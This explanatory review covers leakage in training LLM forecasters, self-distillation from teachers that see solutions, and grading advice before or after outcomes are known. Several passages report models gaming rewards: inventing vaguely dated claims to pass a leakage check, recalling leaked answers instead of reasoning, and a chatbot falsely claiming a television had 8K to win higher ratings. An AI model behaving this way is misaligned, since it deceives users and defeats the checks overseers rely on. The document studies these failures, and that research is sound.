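A language model learns from text up to a certain date, its *training cutoff*, and may have memorized events from before that date. Sarkar and Vafa gave a model transcripts of companies' earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked what risks each company faced in 2020. "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8% of the answers, although the term did not exist at the time of the calls. A model given candidates' biographies also picked the winners of very close US House elections with 70–80% accuracy, although researchers commonly treat such elections as unpredictable.

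Telling the model not to use later information did not fully prevent it from doing so. Removing names and dates didn't reliably hide them either. A model could still name the company in 70% of cases, and its guesses of the year correlated with the true year at 0.79.

Developers can instead use only events from after the training cutoff, but published cutoffs are approximate. GPT-4o's official cutoff is October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues asked it about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2023, it replied that it had no information about one. When the prompt stated that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date. That answer may have been a guess, because October newspapers had already discussed a visit. A model's release date is a safer limit, provided nobody adds later facts to its standing instructions, but using it leaves fewer resolved questions to train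 on.

### Questions chosen or written with hindsight

"Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" was a reasonable question in 2021. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster that knows the question had an answer by 2025 can rule out "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, had answers that could be deduced this way. If questions with distant deadlines enter the training data only when the event happens early, a model will learn from the rewards to answer "yes" to them, without having to make the deduction.

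Wording can also reveal the answer. Some developers have a program write questions from later news articles, but the news mostly covers things that happened. In one such dataset, simple classifiers answered over 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. One question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. The program also misses some outcomes because the news stops covering them. After a company closes, reporters write less about it, so the program writes few questions about its later revenue, which would be zero.

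To avoid the first problem, Paleka and colleagues recommend including a question only if developers could have confirmed its answer, whatever it turned out to be, by the time they collected the question.

### Why reinforcement learning makes leaks worse

Leakage inflates a model's test scores, and during training it also changes what the model learns. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.7 for an event. In nine attempts out of ten, the model reaches 0.7 by reasoning. In the tenth, it recalls the outcome and gives it a probability of 0.99. With the log score as the reward, reasoning scores −0.61 on average and recall scores −0.01. The average over all attempts is −0.55, which gives recall an advantage of +0.54 and reasoning an advantage of −0.06, so training makes recall more common.

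This is consistent with the proof that rewarding realised outcomes is unbiased. In that proof, I stands for everything the model can observe or know, which now includes the answer. Training correctly finds the best policy for a forecaster that has the answer, but that policy is no use for a new event. If the model still gives a 99% probability to a result that occurs 70% of the time, its average score is −1.39, compared with −0.69 for answering 50% every time.

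Even a vague memory of the result can earn a model much of the reward for knowing it. Zhang and Stadie (2026) calculate in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that moving a forecast halfway to the true result gains 75% of the Brier score improvement available from knowing the answer. For example, if an event happens, raising the forecast from 0.6 to 0.8 cuts the penalty from 0.16 to 0.04. The possible gain is largest when the result was a surprise, so leaks raise the reward most on the questions where reasoning without them scores worst. In *TEMPO*, they argue that a reward for accuracy alone will favour leaked answers, but they did not measure how strongly.

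Training can also create leaks, because each reward changes the model's parameters. If a model trains on a question about who won an election, it can use the answer when it later trains on a question about who won the primaries. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but the model then practises only short-range forecasting, because it has always trained on events shortly before the ones it is forecasting. Paleka and colleagues would like training to penalise memorisation, but don't offer a method.

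### A forecaster trained on resolved news

To prevent leaks, Turtel and colleagues left articles with missing or ambiguous dates out of their training data. They generated each yes-or-no question using only articles from before the cutoff, so its wording could not depend on the result. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, determined the outcomes without access to the forecasts, so its errors could not depend on them.

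The forecaster, Qwen3-32B, trained on 5,120 questions with cutoffs from July 2024 to January 2025. The test questions, with cutoffs from February 2025 onward, included 500 made in the same way as the training questions and 293 that people had written for Metaculus. Lower Brier scores in the table are better.

| | Metaculus questions | Generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.243 |
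| Qwen3-32B, untrained, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.248 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.226 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.198 |

Training reduced the penalty by 27% on the Metaculus questions and by 19% on the generated ones. The trained model also outperformed an untrained model seven times its size.

The main doubt is whether the model could recall outcomes from its pretraining data. Turtel and colleagues state that every training event resolved after the model's training cutoff, but they don't give the date. In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie put the cutoff of a related model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, at about March 2025. If Qwen3-32B has a similar cutoff, its pretraining data may cover most of the training events and some of the test events. Before the forecasting training, the model probably recalled little, since it scored hardly better than the 0.25 it would get for always answering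 50%. But that training could have improved its recall, and testing on events from after the model's release would show whether it did.

Turtel and colleagues also discarded questions that Gemini could not resolve with high confidence, so their selection depended on later facts. If there are fewer reports about events that don't happen, this filter would remove too many questions whose answer is "no".

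### When is a late summary a leak?

Levy's 2025 Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, used market prices instead of outcomes as the target in its main experiment. The questions were the 512 most heavily traded on Polymarket, a prediction market where a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. A model with internet access summarised relevant news for each question. Levy then trained small Qwen models to match the current price, rewarding each forecast with the average log score it would get if the price were the true probability. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from −1.66 to −0.42. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model without this training, scored −0.62.

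One question was whether a ceasefire between Israel and Iran would break by 11 July 2025, but its summary was dated 6 October. Some readers took this for temporal leakage. In a note dated 25 October 2026, Levy replies that the forecast date was the day the summary and the price were collected. Both the model and the market could use everything known by then.

Levy's argument is correct because a leak depends on the date of the forecast, not the question's deadline. But once the deadline has passed, a question mostly tests whether a model can understand a report, so it is a poor test of forecasting. In this case the summary also contained a false claim that the ceasefire had broken, and the model answered 100%, while the market price implied 0.6%.

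A summary that contains the market price is a real leak, since the price is the answer. Levy checked 1,024 summaries, a short and a long one for each of the 512 markets. One contained the exact price and seven contained a figure close to it. Ten others contained old prices that were very different. The eight leaks make up 0.8% of the summaries, and four of them were in the short versions used for the scores above.

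No forecast could score below −5, so Levy calculates that four leaks could change the gap between two models by at most 5 × 4 / 512, or about 0.04. The validation set contained only the last 128 questions, though, so if all four leaks were among them, the limit would be about 0.16. That is still less than the gap of 0.2 to 0.3 between the trained models and Claude, which received the same summaries.

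Levy also tried training on outcomes, with less success. In one experiment, models forecast resolved questions using versions of Wikipedia articles from before the forecast date, and ended up answering 50% to every question. In another, Levy took arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage chance. A random draw with that chance determined the result used for the reward. After 512 examples, the model gave the right number about 65% of the time, compared with 75% when the reward used the right number and about 67.5% when the reward depended only on the answer's format.

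Levy blamed the noise in single outcomes. According to the later note, these experiments used GRPO with division by the standard deviation, which weakens the outcome-based results. But the division usually makes forecasts too extreme, so it doesn't obviously explain why a model would always answer 50%. Turtel and colleagues trained successfully on outcomes without the division, which suggests that noise is not a fundamental obstacle, provided their gains did not come from memory.

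### Training a model to respect the cutoff

A model should not use a fact from 2020 in a forecast set in 2019, but it can use that fact in one set in 2021, so deleting its knowledge of later events is not a general solution. TEMPO instead trains the model to choose evidence according to each forecast's cutoff date.

The model lists factual claims with the dates of their sources, then gives its reasoning and a prediction. A second model checks whether each date is plausible. For example, it would correct a date that put a company's full-year results before the end of that year. A claim counts as leaked if its corrected date is after the cutoff.

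The model writes several answers to each question, and training rewards accuracy only if none of them contains a leaked claim. It reduces that reward for answers with little evidence or short reasoning. If any answer contains a leaked claim, each answer's reward is instead exp(−0.5n), where n is the number of its leaked claims, apart from small bonuses for clean answers. This gives 1 for a clean answer, 0.61 for one leak and 0.37 for two.

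If each answer has an independent 10% chance of containing a leak, the chance that a group of eight has no leaks is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. For the groups of 12 that Zhang and Stadie used, it is about 28%. Accuracy therefore matters little until leaks are rare.

Their first version combined accuracy and leakage in a single weighted reward. Within 50 training steps, the model was inventing vague claims with safe dates, and it cited only 53% of its evidence in its reasoning, down from 88%. By step 200, more than 90% of its answers were in an unusable format. The new rules and quality requirements were partly a response to such failures.

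The table shows the final results for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each cell gives the average share of leaked claims, followed by a performance score from 0 to 1.

| | Stock rankings | Athletes' salaries | Court cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to respect the cutoff | 5.4%, 0.584 | 8.1%, 0.607 | 2.2%, 0.757 |
| Also given date-filtered search results | 9.8%, 0.578 | 18.2%, 0.751 | 3.2%, 0.875 |
| TimeSPEC | 1.7%, 0.517 | 2.6%, 0.638 | 0.1%, 0.824 |
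| TEMPO | 2.5%, 0.625 | 3.7%, 0.658 | 0.7%, 0.804 |
| Untrained model on events after its cutoff | 0.7%, 0.476 | 0.6%, 0.454 | 0.0%, 0.707 |

TimeSPEC, from *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), works when the model is in use. It checks the date of each claim and builds the final answer only from claims that pass. It usually leaked less than TEMPO, but it needs several model calls and about ten searches per answer, and it doesn't change the model's own behaviour.

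TEMPO's greatest weakness is that it checks the dates of claims but not their truth. In one stock-ranking example, the untrained model wrote that Occidental Petroleum's revenue fell by 14% in the third quarter of 2019, while the TEMPO-trained model wrote that it rose by 10%. At least one claim must be false, but both counted as clean. Claims without a date also count as clean. A model could also base its forecast on a remembered result and cite only older evidence.

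Zhang and Stadie compare TEMPO's scores with those in the last row and conclude that TEMPO makes genuine predictions. But hidden memory would also raise its scores, and the newer events may be harder to predict. Running the trained model on the newer events would be a better test. They also prove that training reduces leakage to a low level under certain mathematical assumptions. In their experiments, though, leakage on validation questions about court cases started at around 2% and rose slightly for both models they trained.

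### Estimating how much leakage raises a score

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* estimates how much leakage has raised a model's test score, without changing the model. Researchers often compare a model's performance on questions from before and after its training cutoff, and treat a drop as evidence of leakage. To check this method, Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's documented cutoff. Four still did noticeably better on the older half, although they could not have memorised any of the answers. A model legitimately knows more about the period just before its cutoff, and its knowledge becomes less useful as time passes.

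Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot separate this *recency* effect from leakage, even with unlimited questions. They propose two ways to add the missing information:

- *A jump at the cutoff.* If honest performance changes gradually over time, a sudden drop exactly at the training cutoff must come from leakage.
- *A clean comparison model.* This is a second model that could not have seen the answers and whose knowledge ages in the same way. Suppose the tested model scores 0.06 higher before the cutoff than after it, and the clean model scores 0.04 higher on the same questions. The remaining 0.02 is leakage, and subtracting it from the earlier score gives a *leakage-adjusted score*.

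To test the methods, researchers trained two copies of a model on almost identical text, but only one copy's documents stated the outcomes of forecasting questions. The gain in Brier score from leakage rose steadily with the number of documents per question, from about zero with none to 0.063 with 64. The gain was about 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of questions as on the easiest fifth.

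The estimated jump was 0.052 for the copy with leaks and 0.012 for the copy without them, but the true gain from the leaks averaged only 0.024 per question. Because 83% of the leaked outcomes were "no", the copy with leaks had also learned to favour "no", which lowered its scores after the cutoff and made the jump larger. A jump therefore shows that leakage had some effect, but it may not measure how much the scores from before the cutoff should be lowered.

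Zhang and Stadie compared four leading models with clean models from other developers and found no significant jumps at the leading models' cutoffs. These tests could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.05 to 0.11, so smaller leaks remain possible. Zhang and Stadie did find a jump of 0.078 (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124) when they compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that two earlier GPT models had made before the events resolved, but one side of the cutoff had only 60 questions.

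The methods also depend on the cutoff date and comparison model used. Published cutoffs are accurate only to about a month. A weak comparison model may not benefit from recent knowledge at all, which would make the tested model's leakage look larger than it is. A jump in performance at the cutoff measures leakage only near that date. Using it to adjust an entire backtest requires an assumption about how the model would perform on earlier events without leakage, and that assumption failed on Zhang and Stadie's data from programming problems.

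### Date-limited models and live questions

Sarkar and Vafa recommend models trained only on text from before the events in question, such as the StoriesLM family, which has versions for different dates. These models cannot have memorized the outcomes. They can still have lookahead bias if someone selected their training text with hindsight, for instance by including only articles about companies that survived. They are also much smaller than the leading models, and developers need a separate version for each cutoff date. Testing a small date-limited model also cannot show how much a particular large model relies on leaks.

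Live questions avoid the problem because nobody knows the answer when the model makes its forecast. Paleka and colleagues call them the gold standard for testing. However, training on them means waiting a long time for a reward.

| | Later documents | Memory of outcomes | Questions chosen with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPO | Not tested with search | Reduces dated claims, but may miss hidden use | No protection |
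| Leakage-adjusted scores | Assume the model has no search tools | Estimate the effect on a test | No protection |
| Date-limited models | No protection | Prevent it, unless the text was selected with hindsight | No protection |
| Live questions | Prevent it | Prevent it | Prevent it, unless developers later drop some questions |

Developers can still train on past events if they reserve questions whose outcomes are not yet known for the final test. They could also record the untrained model's forecasts on those questions. If training mainly taught the model to recall answers, its advantage over the untrained model should largely disappear on this test, because neither version could have read the outcomes.

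## What does a model learn from a teacher that has seen the outcome?

Developers who train forecasters try to keep the answer from the model, but another family of methods deliberately gives it to a teacher, and only to the teacher, which then guides the model one word at a time. The teacher is often a copy of the same model with privileged information, such as a worked solution, that the model is not given. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) traces the idea to 2009 work by Vapnik and Vashist, and estimates that more than two hundred papers now belong to the branch in which language models teach themselves.

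A teacher is attractive because it can give a separate signal for every word of an answer, while GRPO gives the whole answer one score. But a teacher that has seen the outcome can also pass on habits that only make sense for someone who knows the outcome.

### How a model can teach itself

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, introduced *on-policy self-distillation* (OPSD). "Distillation" means training one model to match another's probabilities, and "on-policy" means that the training uses the model's own answers. The method works on *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and repeats four steps:

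1. The model being trained, called the student, sees a problem without its solution and writes an answer.
2. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, receives the problem, a worked solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. It writes nothing. Instead it reads the student's answer and, at every position, gives a probability for each token that could come next.
3. The training program measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's at each position.
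4. Training adjusts the student to reduce that distance.

The usual measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If p_T and p_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to a token, the *forward* KL divergence is

KL(teacher ‖ student) = Σ p_T · log(p_T / p_S)

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are the same. Suppose that, partway through a calculation, the student gives 30% to "Wait" and 70% to "So", while the teacher has seen that the calculation is right and gives them 5% and 95%. The divergence is about 0.20, and training makes "Wait" less likely and "So" more likely.

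*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) proposed a closely related method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which the teacher sees feedback on the student's attempt. For example, if the student's program crashes, the teacher may see an error message about a division by zero on line 73 and then reread the program with that in mind.

| | OPSD | SDPO |
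|---|---|---|
| What the teacher sees | A reference solution | Feedback on the attempt, and a successful attempt at the same problem if there is one |
| When that information appears | Before the attempt | After the attempt |
| Measure of distance | Forward KL | Reverse KL in theory, a symmetric measure in practice |
| The teacher's parameters | Fixed | Slowly follow the student's |
| Main tests | Competition mathematics | Programming, science questions, use of software tools |

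Only SDPO's teacher literally sees a later outcome. But in both methods, the teacher has information that the student lacks, and this is enough to cause the bias.

SDPO can also be written as a policy gradient in which the advantage of a token is log(p_T / p_S). The proof that luck averages out applies to realised rewards but not to a teacher's log-probabilities. Hübotter and colleagues call these advantages "inherently biased" for maximising expected reward, and accept the bias in return for less noise. They also tried mixing in GRPO's advantages, which helped the weakest model they tested but slightly hurt the stronger ones.

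### Copying the average of informed teachers

Suppose a fair coin has landed where only the teacher can see it. The student can answer "heads", "tails" or "I cannot know", and "I cannot know" is the right answer for anyone who hasn't seen the coin. The teacher answers with certainty, naming the side it sees.

Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, prove what a student learns in such cases. Let U be the privileged information, q_U the teacher's probabilities after seeing it, and π the student's probabilities. Let q̄ be the average of q_U over everything U could have been, given what the student sees. Then

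E[KL(q_U ‖ π)] = E[KL(q_U ‖ q̄)] + KL(q̄ ‖ π)

This follows from splitting log(q_U / π) into log(q_U / q̄) + log(q̄ / π) and averaging over U. The first term doesn't depend on the student, so training can reduce only the second, which is zero when the student copies the average teacher.

For the coin, the average teacher answers "heads" half the time, "tails" half the time, and never "I cannot know", and the student learns to do the same. The first term is log 2, or about 0.69. No student can remove this loss, because no student is given the result of the flip. More training data would only make the student match the average teacher more closely.

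A forecaster also does badly when it learns from a teacher that knows the result. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the teacher forecasts either 100% or 0%, depending on what happened. The student learns to answer "100%" in 70% of its attempts and "0%" in the rest. Its average Brier score, where higher is better, is −0.42, compared with −0.21 for always answering 70% and −0.25 for always answering 50%. Someone who sampled many answers could recover the correct probability from how often the student answers "100%", but a user who reads one answer gets a confident claim that is wrong 42% of the time.

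The same thing happens with decisions. Suppose the choice is between a safe 5 and a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. A teacher that sees the outcome in advance gambles exactly when the gamble will win, and earns 7 on average. A student that copies it also gambles 40% of the time, but can't tell when the gamble will win. It earns 4.6 on average, less than the 5 it would get by always playing safe.

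These results depend on using the forward KL divergence. The reverse divergence, KL(student ‖ teacher), heavily penalises the student for giving answers that a teacher rates as unlikely. The best student then follows the geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose each teacher gives 90% to the outcome it has seen, 2% to the other outcome and 8% to "I cannot know". The student answers "I cannot know" 8% of the time under forward KL and about 23% of the time under reverse KL, because both teachers give that answer 8%, while each outcome gets only 2% from one of them. This is an improvement, but more than three-quarters of the student's answers still present the result as known.

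Feng and colleagues also show that a student can learn nothing from a teacher that always succeeds. In the task they construct, the teacher sees the student's whole answer, but its advice at each step, averaged over the answers it might have seen, matches what the student already does. When the answer is ten tokens long, the student succeeds once in 512 attempts both before and after training.

Privileged advice can still help when it doesn't cancel out. If teachers would recommend the same first step whatever solution they had seen, the student can learn that step. More generally, Feng and colleagues prove that the advice remains after averaging to the extent that it moves the student, on average, towards tokens that raise the student's own chance of success.

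### The imitation gap

Researchers who train robots by imitation call this problem the *imitation gap*. They often train in a simulator, where an expert program has the exact position of every object, while the robot has only its camera. Suppose a parcel is behind one of two doors. The robot scores 10 points for opening the right door and 0 for the wrong one, but it can first look through a window to see where the parcel is, which deducts 1 point. The expert never looks, because it is given the parcel's position. A robot that copies the expert doesn't look either, so it picks a door at random and scores 5 on average, when looking first would score 9.

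Zhao and colleagues compare their method to DAgger, in which a teacher corrects a robot in the situations the robot reaches. This teaches the robot to recover from its own mistakes, which it could not learn from perfect demonstrations. DAgger doesn't close the imitation gap, because the teacher still never recommends the window.

A model working through a problem can gather information by checking a doubtful step or trying another approach. A teacher that has read the solution has little reason to do either. If this argument is right, students of such teachers will check their work less.

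Mathematics is a milder case than the coin, because the problem determines the answer and an ideal student could work out everything that matters in the solution. A real student halfway through a hard problem often can't tell whether its approach will succeed, and problems that look alike to it may need different methods. For that student, the teacher's knowledge is partly like having seen the coin, though how similar the two cases are is an empirical question.

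### Early gains and later losses

Zhao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on up to 30,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the models' average accuracy, in percent, on three problem sets from the AIME and HMMT competitions. "Best" means the highest score from all the times they tested the model.

| | Before training | GRPO, best | OPSD, after 100 steps | OPSD, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
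| 1.7 billion parameters | 37.1 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| 4 billion | 61.2 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| 8 billion | 61.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

The gain is clear only for the smallest model. For the other two, OPSD beats GRPO only if each method is judged by its best score during training. OPSD used far less text, with one answer of up to 1,024 tokens per problem against GRPO's eight answers of up to 16,000 tokens each. Less text doesn't necessarily mean faster training, since Robert and Qader cite a comparison at equal budgets in which an OPSD step took 20.6 seconds and a GRPO step took 11.2.

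SDPO's results were stronger. On recent LiveCodeBench problems, which come from programming contests, it raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO reached 41.2%. On science questions and tool use, it averaged 70.2% across two models, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. SDPO did worse than GRPO when Hübotter and colleagues used a weaker 1.5-billion-parameter model, perhaps because a weak model makes poor use of feedback.

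SDPO's answers were also less than a third as long as GRPO's on average, which Hübotter and colleagues consider a benefit. In their example, a GRPO-trained model wrote "Wait" 25 times while working on a chemistry question and got it wrong, while the SDPO-trained model answered correctly in about a seventh of the length.

Other researchers found that this brevity can come with lower accuracy. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) reports experiments on five Qwen3 and OLMo models that write long reasoning before they answer. Training with an informed teacher lowered their accuracy on competition mathematics by up to 17% in relative terms, which would take a model from 60% to about 50%. The trained models verified, backtracked and hedged less, even after an adjustment for their shorter answers.

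Another experiment used a larger model as the teacher. This teacher improved the students when it had not seen the solution, but showing it the solution reversed those gains. When a student started to correct itself, the teacher without the solution supported the correction and the teacher with the solution penalised it, as the imitation gap predicts.

Two more groups observed the same change in behaviour. Liu, Delafrooz Noroozi and Madhow (2026), in *MASS*, found that OPSD steadily reduced the use of words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe", and that accuracy peaked early and then declined. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Teacher*, describe teachers that discourage revision at uncertain steps. They also report "reference hallucinations", in which the student justifies a step by citing a reference solution that only the teacher has seen.

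The finding that models check their work less after this training is therefore well replicated, at least in mathematics. The effect on accuracy varies more. A model that repeats "Wait" without finding any errors loses little accuracy when it stops, and several groups still measured gains from ordinary OPSD. Accuracy seems most likely to fall when a model already reasons at length and training continues for a long time.

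### Does the student learn from the solution?

Even when accuracy rises, the solution shown to the teacher may not be the reason. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) traces the solution's influence from the teacher to the student in Qwen3 models of three sizes.

Seeing the solution helped the teacher. On problems that the models had failed in all 12 attempts, it answered 41% to 64% correctly with the solution and at most 3% without it. A solution to a different problem made almost no difference, so the improvement did not come from the extra text alone. About a third of the confirmed improvements closely copied the supplied solution.

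But the teacher was poor at recognising mistakes. Qiu and Agarwal showed it partial answers and asked whether each was correct so far. Although it could see the solution, it caught only 13% to 26% of the partial answers that contained an error. The teacher's probabilities also differed from the student's about as much on correct answers as on incorrect ones, so training did not focus on the errors.

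Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, reached the same conclusion by looking at where students went wrong in logic puzzles and mathematics. Having the solution changed the teacher's probabilities only slightly more at those places than elsewhere. They argue that finding an error requires comparing the solution with the answer step by step, which a teacher that only reads and scores never does. A model with the same information did better when it wrote a critique. A strong model, gpt-5.2, located an error within five sentences in 57% to 67% of the wrong answers. The smallest Qwen3 model did so for 18% to 21% of its own wrong answers.

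If the teacher's signal doesn't mark errors, something else must explain the gains. Qwen3 models have a switch that turns long reasoning, or "thinking", on and off. In Zhao and colleagues' set-up, the teacher scores with thinking on and the student writes its training answers with thinking off, so the teacher has an advantage besides seeing the solution. To separate the two advantages, Qiu and Agarwal also trained students with a teacher that had thinking on but saw only the problem.

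After 100 steps, the students of the uninformed teacher scored higher with thinking off, by 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points from the smallest model to the largest. The 1.4-point difference could be due to chance. After 20 steps, the students whose teacher had seen the solution had led by 1 to 2 points. With thinking on, the differences were small and mixed. The largest gains therefore came mainly from making some of the model's long-reasoning ability available when thinking was off. Qiu and Agarwal cite three other 2026 papers in which gains also remained when the solution was removed or replaced.

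The solution's own effect is easiest to see when teacher and student both have thinking on, because without the solution the two are identical and no training takes place. In this setting, training with ordinary OPSD lowered the students' scores by 1.9 to 3.6 points. A variant called Purified OPSD, which discounts whatever part of the teacher's signal comes only from the solution, raised them by 0.7 to 1.9 points. Privileged information can therefore improve a student, but ordinary OPSD did not do so in this test.

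### A specific hint and a generic one

A study of financial reasoning, *How Much Does the Hint Matter?* (Yu and Gorlla, 2026), raises similar doubts about the content of the teacher's information. Its method is called Fin-SD. When the student fails a problem, a copy of the student receives the right answer, finds the first faulty step and writes a short hint. The training program cuts off the student's answer just before that step. The student then continues for 100 tokens, and a teacher that has read the hint scores each one.

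In one problem, a student applied an allowance for empty flats to all of a building's income. The specific hint was that the allowance applies only to rent, not to income from parking or laundry. For comparison, Yu and Gorlla replaced every specific hint with the sentence "Your mistake is conceptual".

Specific hints raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, by 3.03 points on a set of 238 hard problems, and the generic hint raised it by 3.36 points. The difference is less than one problem, so the two probably worked equally well. Hints from a model six times as large were not materially better.

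Yu and Gorlla suggest that the place of the correction mattered more than its content. Their result fits this, but it comes from one experiment with one student model. The outcome still mattered, because the copy needed the right answer to find the faulty step, and even the generic hint indicated to the teacher that something went wrong there. Information about the outcome therefore influenced training through the choice of where to train, even when the hint itself contained almost no information.

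### What the remedies hide or limit

One group of remedies shows the teacher less than the complete solution. *Adaptive Teacher Exposure for Self-Distillation in LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that researchers had shown the teacher the complete solution by default, without justifying that choice, and varies how much of it the teacher sees. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) replace the solution with something more abstract: the name of a strategy, a way of framing the problem, its category, or only the final answer.

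For the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, the best abstract hint beat the full solution by 1.4 and 1.6 points, and the answer alone did about as well as the full solution. Repeated runs supported the advantage of the framing and category hints for these models. For the smallest model, the full solution was best, perhaps because it needed more help with the steps. The full solution moved the teacher furthest from the student at every size, so a stronger signal was not always more useful.

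MASS also hides parts of the solution, but it makes several incomplete versions by masking different passages at random. The teacher scores the student's answer once with each version, and MASS averages the probabilities. It follows this average more closely where the probabilities are similar across versions. Apart from a further adjustment, the weight on a correction is S / (S + V), where S is the size of the correction and V is the uncertainty from using only a few masks. A correction with S = 0.04 gets a weight of 0.8 if V is 0.01, but 0.25 if V is 0.12.

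PAST gives the teacher more information, showing it the solution and the student's whole attempt, including what comes after the token it is scoring. The method limits how the teacher uses this information by training it to agree with the student on correct attempts and, on failed ones, to find a successful continuation that stays close to what the student would write. The aim is to produce advice that the student can follow without the teacher's information.

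Chen and colleagues change the teacher's internal activity while it scores. They identify one direction in that activity associated with citing the reference and another associated with reconsidering a step, then weaken the first and strengthen the second. Students trained this way reconsidered steps and cited missing references about as often as the original model did, and they were more accurate than students trained with ordinary OPSD.

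Maniparambil and colleagues show the teacher a critique of the student's answer instead of the solution. With a critique from gpt-5.2, the teacher's probabilities shifted clearly at the student's errors. In the logic puzzles, a word such as "Wait" was the teacher's most probable token at 24% of the positions just after an error, compared with 5% when the teacher had the solution. Critiques written by the student had a much weaker effect, so the method may need a stronger outside model, which self-distillation was supposed to make unnecessary.

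| Method | What it hides or limits | Accuracy compared with ordinary OPSD, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract hints | Hide the steps and the answer | −0.3 (1.7B), +1.4 (4B), +1.6 (8B) |
| MASS | Hides random passages and limits unreliable corrections | +5.2 (1.7B), +5.0 (4B), +4.3 (8B), +5.0 (OLMo-7B) |
| PAST | Limits how far the teacher departs from the student | +5.6 (1.7B) |
| Purified OPSD | Limits the signal that comes only from the solution | +6.2 (OLMo-7B) |
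| Fin-SD | Limits training to the first faulty step | +1.8 (GPT-OSS-20B, finance) |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. On the same three competitions, the untrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 61.8% in Zhao and colleagues' tests, 62.1% in Tian and colleagues' and 66.0% in Liu and colleagues'. That 4.2-point spread is about as large as most of the gains. Robert and Qader add that AIME has only thirty questions, and that even random rewards can raise the scores of Qwen models. The teams that proposed MASS and PAST reported those methods' gains themselves. But Qiu and Agarwal tested Purified OPSD independently, and it also did better than ordinary OPSD on programming problems.

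### When the answer is a matter of chance

Nearly all of this evidence comes from problems with a fixed answer, mostly in mathematics. The claim that an informed teacher would stop a student from admitting ignorance about a chance event rests on Feng and colleagues' proof and the related loss of checking and hedging. The remedies might also work differently when the privileged information is the result of a chance event, such as a coin toss.

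Masking would partly help. If half of the masked views hid the result and the teacher said "I cannot know" for those views, the average teacher would say so half the time. It should say so every time, but how often it did would depend on how often the program hid the result.

A forecast can succeed or fail by luck, which would be a problem for methods that treat failed attempts differently from successful ones. PAST would preserve a forecast that happened to come true and revise an equally sensible one that did not. Fin-SD would search an unlucky forecast for its first faulty step, and a model given the result might well label a step faulty even if the reasoning was sound.

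An abstract hint would be safe if someone could have written it before the event, such as a reminder to check how often similar events occur. The uninformed teacher in Qiu and Agarwal's comparison, whose advantage was that it could think at length, would also be safe. It has not seen how the coin landed, so it can still answer "I cannot know", and a student that copies it can learn to do the same.

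## Should evaluators give feedback before or after the outcome is known?

A person or program that grades a model's advice has a problem much like the informed teacher's. Evaluators who grade the advice before the result is known have to predict its consequences, and the model can learn to inflate that prediction instead of improving the advice. If they wait, they tend to judge the decision by its result, even when the result was luck. There is good evidence for both effects, but the first seems to favor grading after the result and the second seems to favor grading before it.

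### Advice that sounds good

In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The chatbot has a product table that the customer can't see. Televisions A and C both have 8K, and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Television B costs $1,010, but the table doesn't give its resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that B had 8K, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

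An immediate rating reflects what Liang and colleagues call the *foresight value*, which is how well the customer expects things to turn out, given what he believes after the conversation. The chatbot helped form those beliefs, so it can raise the rating with a false claim. A similar incentive arises when evaluators see too little of a task, but here the missing information is about the consequences.

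*Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) reports a related failure in a model judge that had no information about outcomes. The paper compared systems that advise on a sequence of interventions, and the judge ranked the system with the worst outcomes first. That system recommended too many interventions, in fluent and confident prose. The paper scored outcomes against an idealised reference, and warns that the finding needs to be tested on other tasks and on real outcomes.

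### Showing the evaluator a simulated result

Waiting for real consequences is slow, and deliberately exposing people to bad advice would be unethical. Liang and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), simulates the consequences instead (Findings of ACL 2026). After the conversation, a real or simulated customer decides what to buy. A *world model*, here a language model, then predicts the result of that decision, and the evaluator sees the prediction before giving feedback.

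The experiments covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. Each task has ten categories, such as laptops, Italian restaurants or data science courses. Each conversation involves three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot has a table that marks every feature as present, absent or unspecified, and the customer has to ask the chatbot for this information.

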